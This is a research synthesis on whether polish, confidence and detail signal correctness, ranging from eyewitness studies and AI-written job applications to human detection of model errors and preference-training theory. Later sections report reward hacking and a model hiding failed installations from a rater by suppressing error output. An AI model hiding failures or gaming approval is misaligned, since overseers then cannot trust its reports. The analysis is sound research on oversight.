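Listeners penalize misplaced confidence, but they have to learn of the mistake first. Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues reported in 2007 that mock jurors found a confident witness more credible than a hesitant one until the jurors learned that both had made a mistake. They then found the witness who had been unsure about the mistaken point more credible.

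Eyewitness research offers the most thorough test of whether confidence predicts accuracy. Courts had grown sceptical of confident witnesses, partly because witnesses who were unsure at a police lineup had become certain by the time of the trial, which contributed to wrongful convictions. In *The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy*, Wixted and Wells (2017) argue that the problem lay largely in how police ran lineups and when they recorded confidence. When police follow what Wixted and Wells call pristine procedures, confidence is a very good guide to accuracy, and witnesses who identify a suspect with high confidence are usually right.

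These procedures protect the link between confidence and memory. The lineup contains only one suspect, who doesn't stand out from the others. The officer in charge doesn't know which person is the suspect, and warns the witness that the culprit may be absent. The witness states their confidence at once, before anyone can tell them that they picked the "right" person, because such feedback makes witnesses more confident without improving their memory.

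How far this applies to real lineups is less clear. In a commentary summarized by the Association for Psychological Science, Elizabeth Loftus and Rachel Greenspan found that police follow some pristine procedures more consistently than others, and asked how courts should interpret lineups that meet only some of the conditions. Mickes, Clark and Gronlund (2017) warn against assuming that confidence is worthless unless every condition holds, because the data suggest that confidence and accuracy are strongly related even with some imperfect procedures.

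An honest witness's first statement of confidence is informative because a strong memory tends to make the witness both accurate and confident. Unlike the speaker in the calculation above, the witness isn't weighing a penalty. The link between confidence and accuracy weakens when something other than memory, such as an officer's praise, raises the witness's confidence.

### Detail

Brad Bell and Elizabeth Loftus showed in the late 1980s that trivial detail makes testimony more persuasive. Mock jurors read summaries of a robbery and murder trial in which a witness either named the items a customer had bought or mentioned them only in general terms. The specific testimony could sway verdicts even when the detail had nothing to do with the culprit, apparently because jurors inferred that the witness had a good memory.

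Remembering more detail doesn't always mean a witness is right. In a 1981 study of a staged theft, Gary Wells and Michael Leippe found that witnesses who correctly identified the thief remembered peripheral details less well than those who picked an innocent person. A witness who is studying the room pays less attention to the thief's face.

Detail is a somewhat better guide to whether someone is lying. In a 2003 meta-analysis of deception studies by Bella DePaulo and colleagues, liars gave fewer details than truth-tellers by about 0.3 standard deviations. With equal numbers of lies and truths, that is a correlation of about 0.15 between detail and honesty, which is too weak to show whether a particular statement is a lie. The finding also concerns deliberate lies, and a sincere but mistaken witness may give as much detail as an accurate one.

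### Why cost matters

In 1973, the economist Michael Spence showed that a cue can reveal a hidden quality if producing it costs more for people who lack that quality. Suppose a carefully tailored job application takes $5 worth of effort for a well-suited worker and $20 for a poorly suited one, and raises either worker's expected earnings by $10. Only the well-suited worker will write one, so the application helps an employer tell the two apart. If software lowers the cost to $1 for both, both will write one and the employer can no longer use it to tell them apart.

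Like fluency, confidence and detail are useful guides to truth only when they are harder or riskier to produce for someone who is wrong or ignorant. Confidence is informative when bluffers face consequences for their mistakes, and detail is informative when inventing it is harder than remembering it. These cues can still be easy for truthful people to produce, as confidence is for an honest witness.

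### Applications and manuscripts written with language models

Language models have made polished writing easy to produce for nearly everyone, and several studies have measured how this has affected polish as a sign of merit. These studies compare people writing with and without a language model. None compares a model before and after preference training, so they test the effect of easily produced, fluent text in general. They also examine polish as a sign of an applicant's ability or a paper's quality, rather than of whether an answer is correct.

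*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) comes closest to measuring both halves of the lens. It studies applications for coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where workers bid for short tasks. A language model scored each application from 0 to 18, mainly on how closely the application addressed the particular job. The table compares the period before ChatGPT's release with the period after late March 2024.

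| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average tailoring score | 5.16 | 7.50 |
| Price cut that raised the chance of being hired as much as one standard deviation more tailoring | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Change in the chance of a five-star job for each extra point of tailoring | +1.7 percentage points | 0.0 |

The second row is cue utilization and the third is cue validity. Tailoring stopped predicting good work, but employers kept rewarding it, though less than before. The validity estimates call for some caution because Galdin and Silbert could observe only the work of people who were hired (8,185 workers before and 1,659 after). An employer who hires someone despite a generic application has probably seen some other strength, which hides part of the cue's value. This problem affects both periods, but the later estimate is precise enough to rule out an effect as large as the earlier one.

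The change in effort fits Spence's account. Before language models, workers who spent longer on an application wrote a more tailored one, and time spent predicted good work. Among applications written with the website's own AI tool, those that took longer were less tailored. Applications from the tool scored 11.88 on average, which few workers had reached by hand.

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied 5.8 million applications on the same website from around the launch of that tool in April 2023. They measured tailoring by the overlap in distinctive words between the application and the job post. The association between tailoring and a callback, meaning a private conversation with the employer, fell by 52%. The drop appeared in the first month and was larger among experienced employers. Employers couldn't reliably tell which applications were written without the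 tool, and the association fell by 36% even for those, so workers who still put in the effort got less credit for it.

Employers instead gave more weight to a worker's record. The association between callbacks and reputation scores rose by 22%, which helps established workers at the expense of newcomers. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring or job completion over the few months they studied. Employers may have made up for the lost signal, or the damage may have been too small or too slow to detect.

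Two field experiments in *Labor market signals* (2026) found that language models improved cover letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but didn't lead to more interview invitations, because the improvements were mostly in standard passages that recruiters gave little weight. Recruiters who learned that applicants were using language models placed a higher value on good letters written by people.

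Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* that complex writing, a traditional cue to quality in science, had become a bad sign in manuscripts that seemed to have had help from a language model. They estimated which of some 264,000 manuscripts written since 2023 had such help from the words in their abstracts, and measured complexity by the length of sentences and words. More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication in a peer-reviewed journal or conference among manuscripts without signs of help, but a lower chance among those with them. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine learning conference showed the same pattern.

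Complex writing in this study is harder to read, so it is nearly the opposite of what psychologists mean by fluency. Publication also depends on reviewers' judgment, so it doesn't measure quality directly. If reviewers recognize a language model's style and distrust it, complex papers would be published less often even if their science were equally good. Authors who rely on a language model may also differ from other authors in many ways, and the detection method is imperfect.

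### When cheap writing helps the reader

When AI makes writing easier, whether a cue becomes less informative depends on who gains most. In *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026) show this with a simple model. The quality of a pitch is the sum of the writer's effort, their expertise, the boost they get from AI, and random noise. In equilibrium all writers make the same effort, so effort doesn't help the reader tell them apart.

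Suppose expertise and noise each have a variance of 1 and the boost from AI has a variance of 2. Without AI, the quality of a pitch correlates with expertise at 1/√2, or 0.71. If AI helps people by amounts unrelated to their expertise, the boost acts as extra noise and the correlation falls to 1/√4, or 0.50. If the boost has a covariance of 1 with expertise, so that experts tend to gain more, the correlation rises to 2/√6, or 0.82. With these variances, AI makes pitches more informative about expertise once the covariance exceeds about 0.62.

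Cowgill and colleagues tested the idea in 2023 with 343 people who wrote cover letters or business pitches, both in a field they knew and in one they didn't. Each person wrote first without ChatGPT and then with it. The 801 evaluators knew which texts had its help, and estimated the chance that each writer was an expert. The texts written with ChatGPT earned slightly higher ratings, but the average estimate stayed at 45%, so evaluators had allowed for the polish. However, they became worse at separating experts from novices. The researchers estimated the loss of accuracy at 4% to 9%, depending on the measure. The loss is small and somewhat uncertain. The average squared error rose by only about 1%, which could be chance, and the larger figures come from measures of evaluators' uncertainty and of errors on a logarithmic scale.

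The result was the opposite for writers from countries where English isn't the main language. ChatGPT improved experts' pitches more than novices', perhaps because the experts knew enough of their field's English vocabulary to direct the tool well. Evaluators judged these writers' expertise more accurately when the writers could use ChatGPT than when they wrote alone.

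## How often do people catch a model's wrong answers?

On most tasks researchers have tested, people miss many of a model's wrong answers, often a third or more. They catch the most when an answer is easy to check. The rate also depends on who is reading, how much time they have, and whether the model made the errors itself or researchers planted them.

### Reasoning problems

In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Natalie Friedman and colleagues at the software company SAP asked 24 professionals, in fields from finance to healthcare, to judge 15 short explanations by GPT-5. Participants did best with wrong answers of medium length. The problems came from a modified Watson–Glaser test, a critical thinking test that employers give to job applicants. One problem includes the statement that freedom of speech is an important right in modern society. The task is to decide whether this assumes that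 free speech hasn't always been important to democracy. GPT-5 answered that it doesn't, because the statement concerns only the present.

Participants judged whether each of 15 model responses was correct. Eight were correct, and in the other seven the researchers had planted an error in the conclusion but left the reasoning intact. They paid participants $70 an hour and report no time limit. The problems require logic more than outside facts, so a web search probably wouldn't have helped much. The table gives the estimated rates, with 95% intervals in brackets.

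| Length of response | Wrong responses rejected | Right responses accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 25% (13–42%) | 72% (53–85%) |
| Medium | 54% (36–71%) | 81% (72–88%) |
| Long | 31% (17–49%) | 80% (54–93%) |

Participants accepted about 75% of the short wrong responses and 72% of the short right ones, so they couldn't tell which short responses were right. Their sensitivity (d′) was about 1.0 for medium-length responses and 0.3 for long ones.

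The intervals are wide because there were only seven wrong responses, two or three at each of the three lengths, so one unusually tricky problem could account for much of the difference. The intervals allow for some problems being harder than others but not for some people being better judges, so the true uncertainty may be larger. The researchers also didn't set the lengths. They sorted GPT-5's responses, which ran from 42 to 150 words, into three groups afterwards, so the medium responses may have differed from the rest in other ways. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people miss many errors than that medium length helps people catch them.

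Because the researchers altered only the conclusion, each wrong response contradicted itself. A reader who followed the reasoning could catch the error without knowing anything else about the subject. Some did, and one commented, "the breakdown seems fine but then there is a switch at the end". Others trusted the reasoning and accepted the conclusion too.

In another respect, these errors may be harder to catch than natural ones. A model making its own mistake may hedge or leave a visible gap in the argument, but these responses kept the wording GPT-5 had used to reach the right answer. The experiment therefore can't show how often people would catch GPT-5's own reasoning mistakes.

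### Programming

*Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues, 2023) was an early study of errors a model made on its own, and it let participants check the answers. The participants were 12 programmers, 11 of them students. The questions came from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. For each one, participants rated an answer by a person and an answer by the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. ChatGPT's answers were wrong for five of the eight questions used in the study.

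Participants could search the web, read documentation and run the code, but they couldn't use Stack Overflow or ask ChatGPT. They had 20 minutes and got through five questions on average, or about two minutes per answer. They identified 61% of the wrong answers, but this figure is rough because there were only 56 ratings of ChatGPT's answers in total.

The type of error may help explain why web searches and test runs didn't catch more wrong answers. Kabir and colleagues also examined 517 ChatGPT answers and found errors in 52%. In more than half of the wrong answers, ChatGPT had misunderstood the question. For example, when someone asked why the file upload option wasn't showing on a web page, ChatGPT gave advice about file paths and other aspects of sending a file. Such advice can be accurate without solving the problem, so a reader who looks up each statement may find nothing wrong.

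### General knowledge and everyday tasks

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) tested people recruited online, most of them not experts, on a wider range of tasks. Participants saw answers that models had actually given to sums, anagrams, geography and science questions, and practical requests such as rearranging a timetable. They marked each answer as correct, incorrect or avoiding the question, or said they were unsure. According to Engadget's *Advanced AI chatbots are less likely to admit they don't have all the answers*, participants typically mistook between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers for right ones.

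Zhou and colleagues found that the models made more mistakes on hard questions, and that people can recognize which questions are hard. Yet participants did not reject answers to hard questions more often.

People reliably caught errors only in easy sums and in a wide range of anagrams. Unscrambling "ngiotuq" can take a while, but anyone who sees the answer "quoting" can compare the letters in a few seconds. A reader needs a map and population figures to check a model's answer about the largest city within 98 km of Altea, Spain.

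Zhou and colleagues also compared models released between 2020 and 2023. Early models often produced text that obviously didn't answer the question. Larger models with more training to follow instructions nearly always gave an answer, so more of their failures were plausible wrong answers. Readers can then accept more errors without getting worse at spotting them. Suppose a reader misses 30% of plausible wrong answers. If an early model fails on 60 questions out of 100 but produces obvious nonsense on 50 of them, the reader accepts 3 wrong answers. If a later model fails on only 40 but all 40 answers are plausible, the reader accepts 12.

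This comparison can't isolate the effect of preference training, because the newer models differed from the older ones in size and in several kinds of training. The study also left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

### Medicine

Recent medical studies have tested specialists on newer models. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries answer 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians answered each question unaided, then could change their answer after seeing the one given by an assistant built on Meta's Llama-4 Scout, along with passages it had retrieved from guidelines and a textbook. The wrong answers they saw were mistakes the assistant had actually made. The researchers told the physicians not to consult books or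 colleagues, and expected the session to take 20 to 30 minutes, or less than two minutes per question.

In 48 cases, a physician had the right answer before the assistant offered a wrong one. The physicians kept their own answer in 65% of these cases (95% interval, 51% to 78%), but did so much less often when they thought a cited passage supported the assistant.

That figure leaves out the physicians who were wrong from the start, but the published counts make it possible to include them. The assistant was wrong on 92 of 736 occasions. On those occasions, physicians had the right answer 48 times before they saw the assistant's answer and 31 times afterwards, a fall from 52% to 34%. None of the 44 who had started with a wrong answer recovered. (Some of them may have kept a different wrong option instead of accepting the assistant's.)

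When the assistant was right, the physicians' accuracy rose from 73% to 90%. They did worse on the questions it got wrong, but it was right often enough that their overall accuracy rose from 71% to 83%.

A randomized trial tested whether training in the use of AI protects physicians from bad advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* compares two groups of AI-trained physicians, one given recommendations with errors and the other given error-free ones. The physicians could choose whether to use the recommendations, which came from ChatGPT-4o according to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?*. The newsletter AI-Rx reports that diagnostic accuracy was 84.9% in the error-free group and 14 percentage points lower in the other. For the physicians' top choice of diagnosis, the gap was 18.3 points. These figures measure the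 harm done by bad advice, not the share of errors physicians caught, but they show that training did not prevent the harm.

In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), physicians working with a model that reasoned without using tools trusted an incorrect output 67 times and distrusted a correct one 37 times. The paper's percentages for these counts, 27.4% and 52.9%, appear to be shares of the outputs that physicians trusted and distrusted. If so, about 100 of the outputs were wrong, and physicians trusted about two thirds of those. With a model that could use tools, they made significantly fewer mistakes of both kinds combined.

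### Do experts catch more errors?

We can't tell from the rates in these studies whether experts do better than laypeople, because the two groups were given different tasks. Zhou and colleagues' online participants checked anagrams and sums, and missed 10% to 40% of wrong answers. The dermatologists were given medical exam questions, and gave up a right answer for a wrong one 35% of the time.

Comparing people with different levels of expertise is fairer when they all see the same material. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes such an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, who had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows the share of mammograms that radiologists rated correctly.

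| Experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did about equally well when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the most experienced radiologists gave more than twice as many correct ratings as the least experienced, but even they were wrong more than half the time.

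Each suggestion was only a category on a standard scale, with no fluent explanation to make it persuasive. People may follow bad advice just because they believe a capable system gave it, so surface cues can't be the whole reason they accept wrong answers. However, three in every ten suggestions were wrong, which may be far more than in a real product.

Other medical evidence also suggests that experienced people catch more errors. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong AI outputs more often than others do. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, six physicians edited notes that a language model had drafted. One draft described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the physicians removed the passage, and the one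 who left it in was the least experienced. This is only one error, but the model made it on its own during a realistic task.

In the programming study, Kabir and colleagues found no significant link between familiarity with a topic and missing errors, although half of the participants blamed their mistakes on a lack of expertise. With only 12 participants, the researchers could easily have missed a real link.

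### Time and the habit of checking

People may not check an answer thoroughly even when they are allowed to. Hosking and colleagues told their crowdworkers to look facts up, but they worked quickly and marked far fewer factual errors than the researchers found. The researchers had more expertise as well as more time, so we can't attribute the gap to time alone. None of the experiments described here varied the time limit, so they can't show how many more errors people would catch with more time.

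Outside experiments, readers decide how much to check a model's answers. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed a representative sample of 1,503 people in the United States for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*. Most knew that AI makes mistakes, and many said they checked its output, for example against other websites.

In the survey *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, clinicians said they verified about 70% of the text that AI drafted for them. The paper notes that they may sensibly skip the passages least likely to contain errors, or they may have become complacent. Clinicians who trusted the tools more checked less, while those who had come across errors before checked more. Both surveys rely on self-reports, and people may overstate how carefully they check.

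### Do successful readers use better cues, or do they check?

The evidence suggests that people catch errors mostly by checking the content, but no experiment described here randomly assigned some readers to check it and others only to read it.

The programmers in Kabir and colleagues' study could tell which of two answers came from ChatGPT 81% of the time, mainly from its formal language, layout and length. But they still missed 39% of the wrong answers. When the researchers asked why, seven of the 12 said that ChatGPT's explanations had seemed logical and insightful, or that its solutions were thorough and easy to read.

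To find errors, ten of the programmers read the answers looking for flaws in the logic, and seven searched for terms they didn't know. All of them ran code from at least one answer. They tended to miss errors when checking meant running code or reading long documentation. This fits Zhou and colleagues' results on anagrams and the finding in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify.

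People's own accounts are similar. In the interviews for *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025), most participants said they could generally tell when ChatGPT was wrong, especially on subjects they knew. Some compared its answers with search results or other sources. One participant relied on a surface cue, sometimes suspecting an error because ChatGPT had put something in "a weird way". These are participants' impressions, which can't account for errors they never noticed.

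Readers can sometimes check an answer without consulting another source. In Friedman and colleagues' experiment, a careful reader could catch every planted error by comparing the conclusion with the reasoning above it. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow*, a review, describes a similar test on 200 radiology reports with planted errors, such as spelling mistakes and confusions of left and right. Senior radiologists caught 89.3% of the errors, and less senior ones caught 80.0%. However, the reports were not a chatbot's answers, and the radiologists' only task was to look for mistakes.

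Omissions are harder to catch, because neither the wording nor a check of each statement will reveal them. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts medical notes from speech, reports that human checking cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. But it warns that missing information may be especially hard to notice, since the reader has to know what should have been there.

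## Why would training for approval make a cue less informative?

The argument is that raters who can't check an answer reward it for looking good, and a model can make an answer look good more easily than it can make it right. Training therefore polishes wrong answers as well as right ones, so polish stops helping readers tell them apart.

This is a case of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) quotes his 1975 version, that a statistical pattern will "tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Most people now say more simply that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

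The first step has good support, since people give higher ratings to longer and more assertive answers. The rest of the argument depends on how easily a model can produce polished answers and how much raters also reward correctness.

### A worked example

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. Before preference training, 90% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones are polished. That makes 54 polished right answers and 16 polished wrong ones, so a polished answer is right 77% of the time. Now suppose training raises the two rates to 97% and 85% without changing which answers are right. That makes about 58 polished right answers and 34 polished wrong ones, so a polished answer is right only 63% of the time, but a reader who learned the cue before training still assumes 77%.

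Unpolished answers are still usually wrong after training, with 23% of them right compared with 20% before. But they fall from 30% of all answers to about 8%, so they include only 6 of the 40 errors, down from 24. A reader who accepts every polished answer and rejects the rest now accepts 34 wrong answers instead of 16. The likelihood ratio of polish falls from 2.25 to 1.14, and its validity, the correlation with correctness, falls from 0.53 to 0.22.

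The example holds accuracy at 60%, which may understate the benefit of preference training. If accuracy had risen to 75%, a polished answer would again be right 77% of the time, as the reader assumed. But polish would still be little help in deciding which answers to doubt. The reader would accept about 21 wrong answers, more than before training, even though the model made fewer mistakes.

### Is polish cheaper than correctness?

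In RLHF, the closest equivalent to the effort a job applicant puts into a letter is the penalty for drifting away from the starting model. A change therefore incurs little penalty if the starting model already produces that kind of answer fairly often.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses this with a standard formula for the ideal result of such training. In this formula, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the optimization, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. A feature therefore becomes more common exactly when the starting model's answers that have it average a higher e^(βr) than those that lack it.

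The formula nearly reproduces the worked example. Suppose polish raises the reward equally for right and wrong answers, enough to multiply the odds of a polished answer by 8.5, and has no effect on correctness. The share of wrong answers that are polished then rises from 40% to 85% (odds of 40:60 to 340:60), while the share of right answers rises from 90% to about 99% (90:10 to 765:10). Polish therefore becomes less informative even if raters don't prefer polished errors to polished truths, because most right answers were already polished.

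The same reward increases correctness much more on questions the model can already partly answer than on questions it can't. If the starting model gives the right answer half the time, multiplying the odds by 8.5 raises that to 89%. If it gives the right answer once in a thousand attempts, the result is still below 1%. But a model that writes well can polish its answers to both kinds of question. Real training only approximates the formula, but this difference between correctness and polish is the best reason to accept the second step of the argument.

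In one experiment, a model readily picked up the surface features it was rewarded for. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, on 476 yes-or-no legal questions. A hand-written formula rewarded citations, legal jargon and length, but gave no credit for correct answers. Citations rose from 0.06 to 0.61 per answer, jargon terms from 0.09 to 1.08, and average length from 107 to 193 words. A separate correctness score, not used in training, stayed close to zero, the score expected from guessing.

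Accuracy fell from 50% to 7%, mostly because answers grew until they hit the length limit, which cut off the final line containing the yes or no. The experiment shows that surface features can increase without any gain in correctness when only those features are rewarded. Human approval is a different target because it depends partly on correctness.

### How hard the training pushes

Goodhart's law doesn't specify how much pressure makes a measure unreliable. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible answers to one prompt. Each answer's reward is a weighted average of its true acceptability (60%) and an irrelevant feature (40%).

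| Answer | Probability before training | True acceptability | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

Average acceptability starts at 0.74. With a fairly strong penalty for drift (λ = 0.1), training mostly replaces B with A, and the average rises to 0.82. With a penalty twenty times weaker, the worst answer, C, becomes the most common because its reward is slightly higher than A's, and the average drops to 0.55. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes a similar pattern in language models, where high reward goes with real quality early in training, but superficial features dominate once strong optimization produces answers unlike those the reward model learned from.

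Whether the harmful phase arrives depends on how often the measure is extremely far from the true goal. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the distribution of this discrepancy. The law is more likely to hold when the tail is long, meaning that extreme discrepancies are more common. In what they call the weak form of the law, pushing the measure too far is useless for the goal, and in the strong form it does harm.

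*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) adds a case in which the measure loses its correlation with the goal while the goal keeps improving. Similarly, a chatbot's answers might keep getting better while their polish becomes less and less useful for judging which ones to trust.

### Four ways a cue can change

Polished answers can become less reliable for several reasons, some of which harm readers more than others. The lens model equation helps separate these reasons. In it, R_e is how well the cues predict correctness, R_s is how consistently the reader uses them, and G is how well the reader's weighting of the cues matches their actual relationship to correctness.

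Training may raise a cue by the same amount in every answer. If it makes every answer 50 words longer, the correlation between length and correctness doesn't change, because adding a constant to a cue leaves its correlations the same. R_e, G, R_s and achievement don't change either, as long as the reader's trust rises steadily with length. But the reader now trusts every answer more, and is overconfident unless accuracy has risen too. The equation doesn't measure this overconfidence. In signal detection terms, the reader's criterion shifts while their sensitivity stays the same. They could correct the mistake just by learning the model's overall accuracy.

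A cue may also reach a ceiling and stop varying. If every answer sounds certain, a certain tone can't show which ones are right. R_e then drops to whatever the remaining cues can support, however skilled people are at reading tone. In Sahoo and Shenk's experiment, the spread of answer lengths shrank by roughly 60% as most answers reached the length limit. That limit was artificial, but certainty has a natural maximum because wording can't express more than complete confidence.

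Training does the most damage when it increases a cue more in wrong answers than in right ones. R_e then falls even though the cue still varies. If the cue becomes more common in wrong answers than in right ones, a reader who still interprets it the old way does worse than chance. For a reader who relies on a single cue, G then flips from 1 to −1. For a reader who uses several, G falls further the more weight they give to the reversed cue.

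Training for approval may add the most polish to wrong answers because they start with less. Cui and colleagues found this pattern among job applicants, where an AI writing tool improved tailoring least for workers who already wrote well-tailored cover letters. After the tool launched, the correlation between tailoring and job offers became negative. Raters could make the problem worse if they rely on polish mainly for hard questions, where they can't check the answers and errors are most common.

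These changes can occur together. In the worked example, polish rises by 45 percentage points in wrong answers and 7 in right ones, where it comes close to its ceiling. None of this affects what readers know about the subject from elsewhere. That knowledge enters the equation through C, which is multiplied by √(1−R_e²), a factor that grows as R_e falls. If polish were the only cue, this factor would rise from 0.85 to 0.98.

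Finally, training may create a selection effect by fixing the obvious errors. The remaining errors are then harder to spot, even if training disguised none of them. Suppose that, in the worked example, training turns 20 of the 24 unpolished wrong answers into polished right ones and leaves the other 80 answers unchanged. The table compares this with the original example.

| Per 100 answers | Before training | Errors disguised | Errors fixed |
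|---|---|---|---|
| Right, polished | 54 | 58 | 74 |
| Right, unpolished | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| Wrong, polished | 16 | 34 | 16 |
| Wrong, unpolished | 24 | 6 | 4 |
| Share of wrong answers that are polished | 40% | 85% | 80% |
| Chance that a polished answer is right | 77% | 63% | 82% |
| Validity of polish | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.17 |

For a reader who accepts polished answers, the false positive rate doubles from 40% to 80% when training fixes errors, rising almost as much as when training disguises them. But this reader accepts the same 16 wrong answers as before, and 20 more right ones. The validity of polish also falls slightly further than when training disguises errors. A higher false positive rate or a lower validity therefore isn't enough to show that training made errors look better. Researchers also need to know how many errors there were, and preferably what happened to the answer to each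 question.

### How using a cue can spoil it

Frankel and Kartik study people who adjust what a decision-maker sees. A search engine, for example, ranks websites by their text, and some owners rewrite the text to rank higher. In the model, each site has a natural level of the cue, which is what the search engine wants to know, and a gaming ability, which determines how far the owner raises it. The search engine sees only

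x = η + mβγ

where η is the natural level, γ is gaming ability, β is the weight the search engine gives the cue, and m is how easy the cue is to manipulate in general.

If the search engine ignores the cue (β = 0), nobody manipulates it and it matches the natural level. Suppose η and γ are unrelated and have equal variance, and m is 1. The correlation between the cue and the natural level is then 1/√(1 + β²), which is 0.89 when β is 0.5, 0.71 when β is 1, and 0.45 when β is 2. In lens-model terms, the cue's validity falls because its utilization rises. *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) found that as the incentive to manipulate grows, the cue becomes more informative about gaming ability and less informative about natural behaviour.

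A naive search engine would estimate the weight from data collected before anyone manipulated the cue, and choose a weight of 1. Once owners adapted, its average squared error would be no lower than if it had ignored the cue. If it kept re-estimating as they adapted, it would settle on a weight of about 0.68 and cut that error by about two thirds. Committing to a weight of 0.59 would do slightly better, because a lower weight gives owners less reason to manipulate the cue. By the same logic, polish might stay more informative if raters rewarded it somewhat less than the evidence at the time justified.

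The cue loses information in this model only because gaming ability varies. If every owner could raise the cue equally, it would remain a perfect guide, just as adding 50 words to every answer wouldn't change how well length predicts correctness. Frankel and Kartik also note that manipulation needn't destroy information if raising the cue is easier for those with more of the hidden quality, a condition from Michael Spence.

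Higher stakes can even make a cue more informative. *Stakes and Signals* examines a standardized test in Brazil that similar students took either as a low-stakes school assessment or as a high-stakes university entrance exam. The gap between rich and poor students was wider on the high-stakes version, probably because wealthier students prepared for it, but its scores better predicted how students did at college.

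Website owners respond to the search engine's current rule, while a chatbot's polish reflects the habits of the people who rated earlier answers. If readers stop trusting polish, the model doesn't change unless a developer trains it again on new ratings. Readers also get little help in adjusting, because they seldom learn which answers were wrong. Employers on Freelancer.com adjusted quickly to AI-written letters, but they could see how the people they hired performed.

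### Raters who see only part of what happened

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses raters who see only some of what a model did. In one example, a model has to install two pieces of software on a user's computer, and the rater sees only the log. The model can run the second installation with a command that suppresses error messages. If that installation fails, the log shows nothing about it, just as if the model had never tried. A rater who thinks hidden failures are rare prefers that log to one showing an error, so training favours hiding the error.

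To define what goes wrong, Lang and colleagues compare how good each outcome looks to the rater with how good it is. The average amount by which outcomes look better than they are is the overestimation error, and the average amount by which they look worse is the underestimation error. They define two failures relative to some reference model:

- Deceptive inflation means that overestimation is higher and the model's apparent performance is also higher.
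- Overjustification means that underestimation is lower but true performance is also lower. A student who spends a whole meeting proving to an adviser that last week's work went well, and leaves no time to plan the next step, overjustifies.

Apparent performance minus true performance always equals overestimation minus underestimation. In the ideal case, RLHF finds the behaviour with the best apparent performance. If the truly best behaviour doesn't look best, the behaviour RLHF finds has higher apparent performance and lower true performance than the truly best one. The gap between apparent and true performance is therefore larger, so overestimation must be higher, underestimation must be lower, or both. Lang and colleagues use this to prove that at least one of these two failures must occur, provided that what happened fully determines what the rater sees. The result also covers DPO.

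The worked example meets the definition of deceptive inflation if the reference is the model before training. For a reader who accepts polished answers, overestimation (the share of all answers that are wrong but accepted) rises from 16% to 34%, while total acceptance rises from 70% to 92%. The inflation counts as deceptive if training systematically produces false beliefs in the reader because they earn approval, whether or not the model intends anything.

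The theorem, however, compares the trained model with an ideal one, not with the same model before training. A model could become both more accurate and less misleading during training and still show deceptive inflation relative to the ideal. The theorem therefore explains why ratings based on partial information create a bad incentive, but it can't show that preference training leaves readers worse off than before. Lang and colleagues tested their examples only in small simulations with an artificial rater.

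### When correctness is the easiest route to approval

The same mathematics supports a more hopeful conclusion when raters see everything that matters. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, we can calculate how much better raters consider one answer than another from the share who prefer it. With enough comparisons, training can recover the value of every answer up to a constant, which is all it needs to find the best behaviour. Raters' random mistakes average out. If raters value correctness and can recognize it, a right answer will win their approval more easily than a polished wrong one.

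Raters who see very little could also avoid being misled if they knew how the model behaves. In the worked example, a rater who knew that polished answers were right 63% of the time would treat each one as 63% likely to be right. The model would then gain nothing on average by making wrong answers look better. Lang and colleagues consider a rater with perfect knowledge and reasoning unrealistic, but a developer could bring raters closer to this by telling them how often polished answers are wrong.

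Even poor raters reward correctness somewhat. Suppose they recognize an error one time in five and then choose the right answer. Otherwise they choose the more polished answer, or pick at random if the two are equally polished. A polished wrong answer then beats a plain right one in 80% of comparisons, which is the danger in the original argument. But when both answers are polished, the right one wins 60% of the time. Once training has polished nearly every answer, correctness is one of the few remaining ways to earn more approval. Polish would no longer help readers spot wrong answers, but training would favor accuracy more than it did before.

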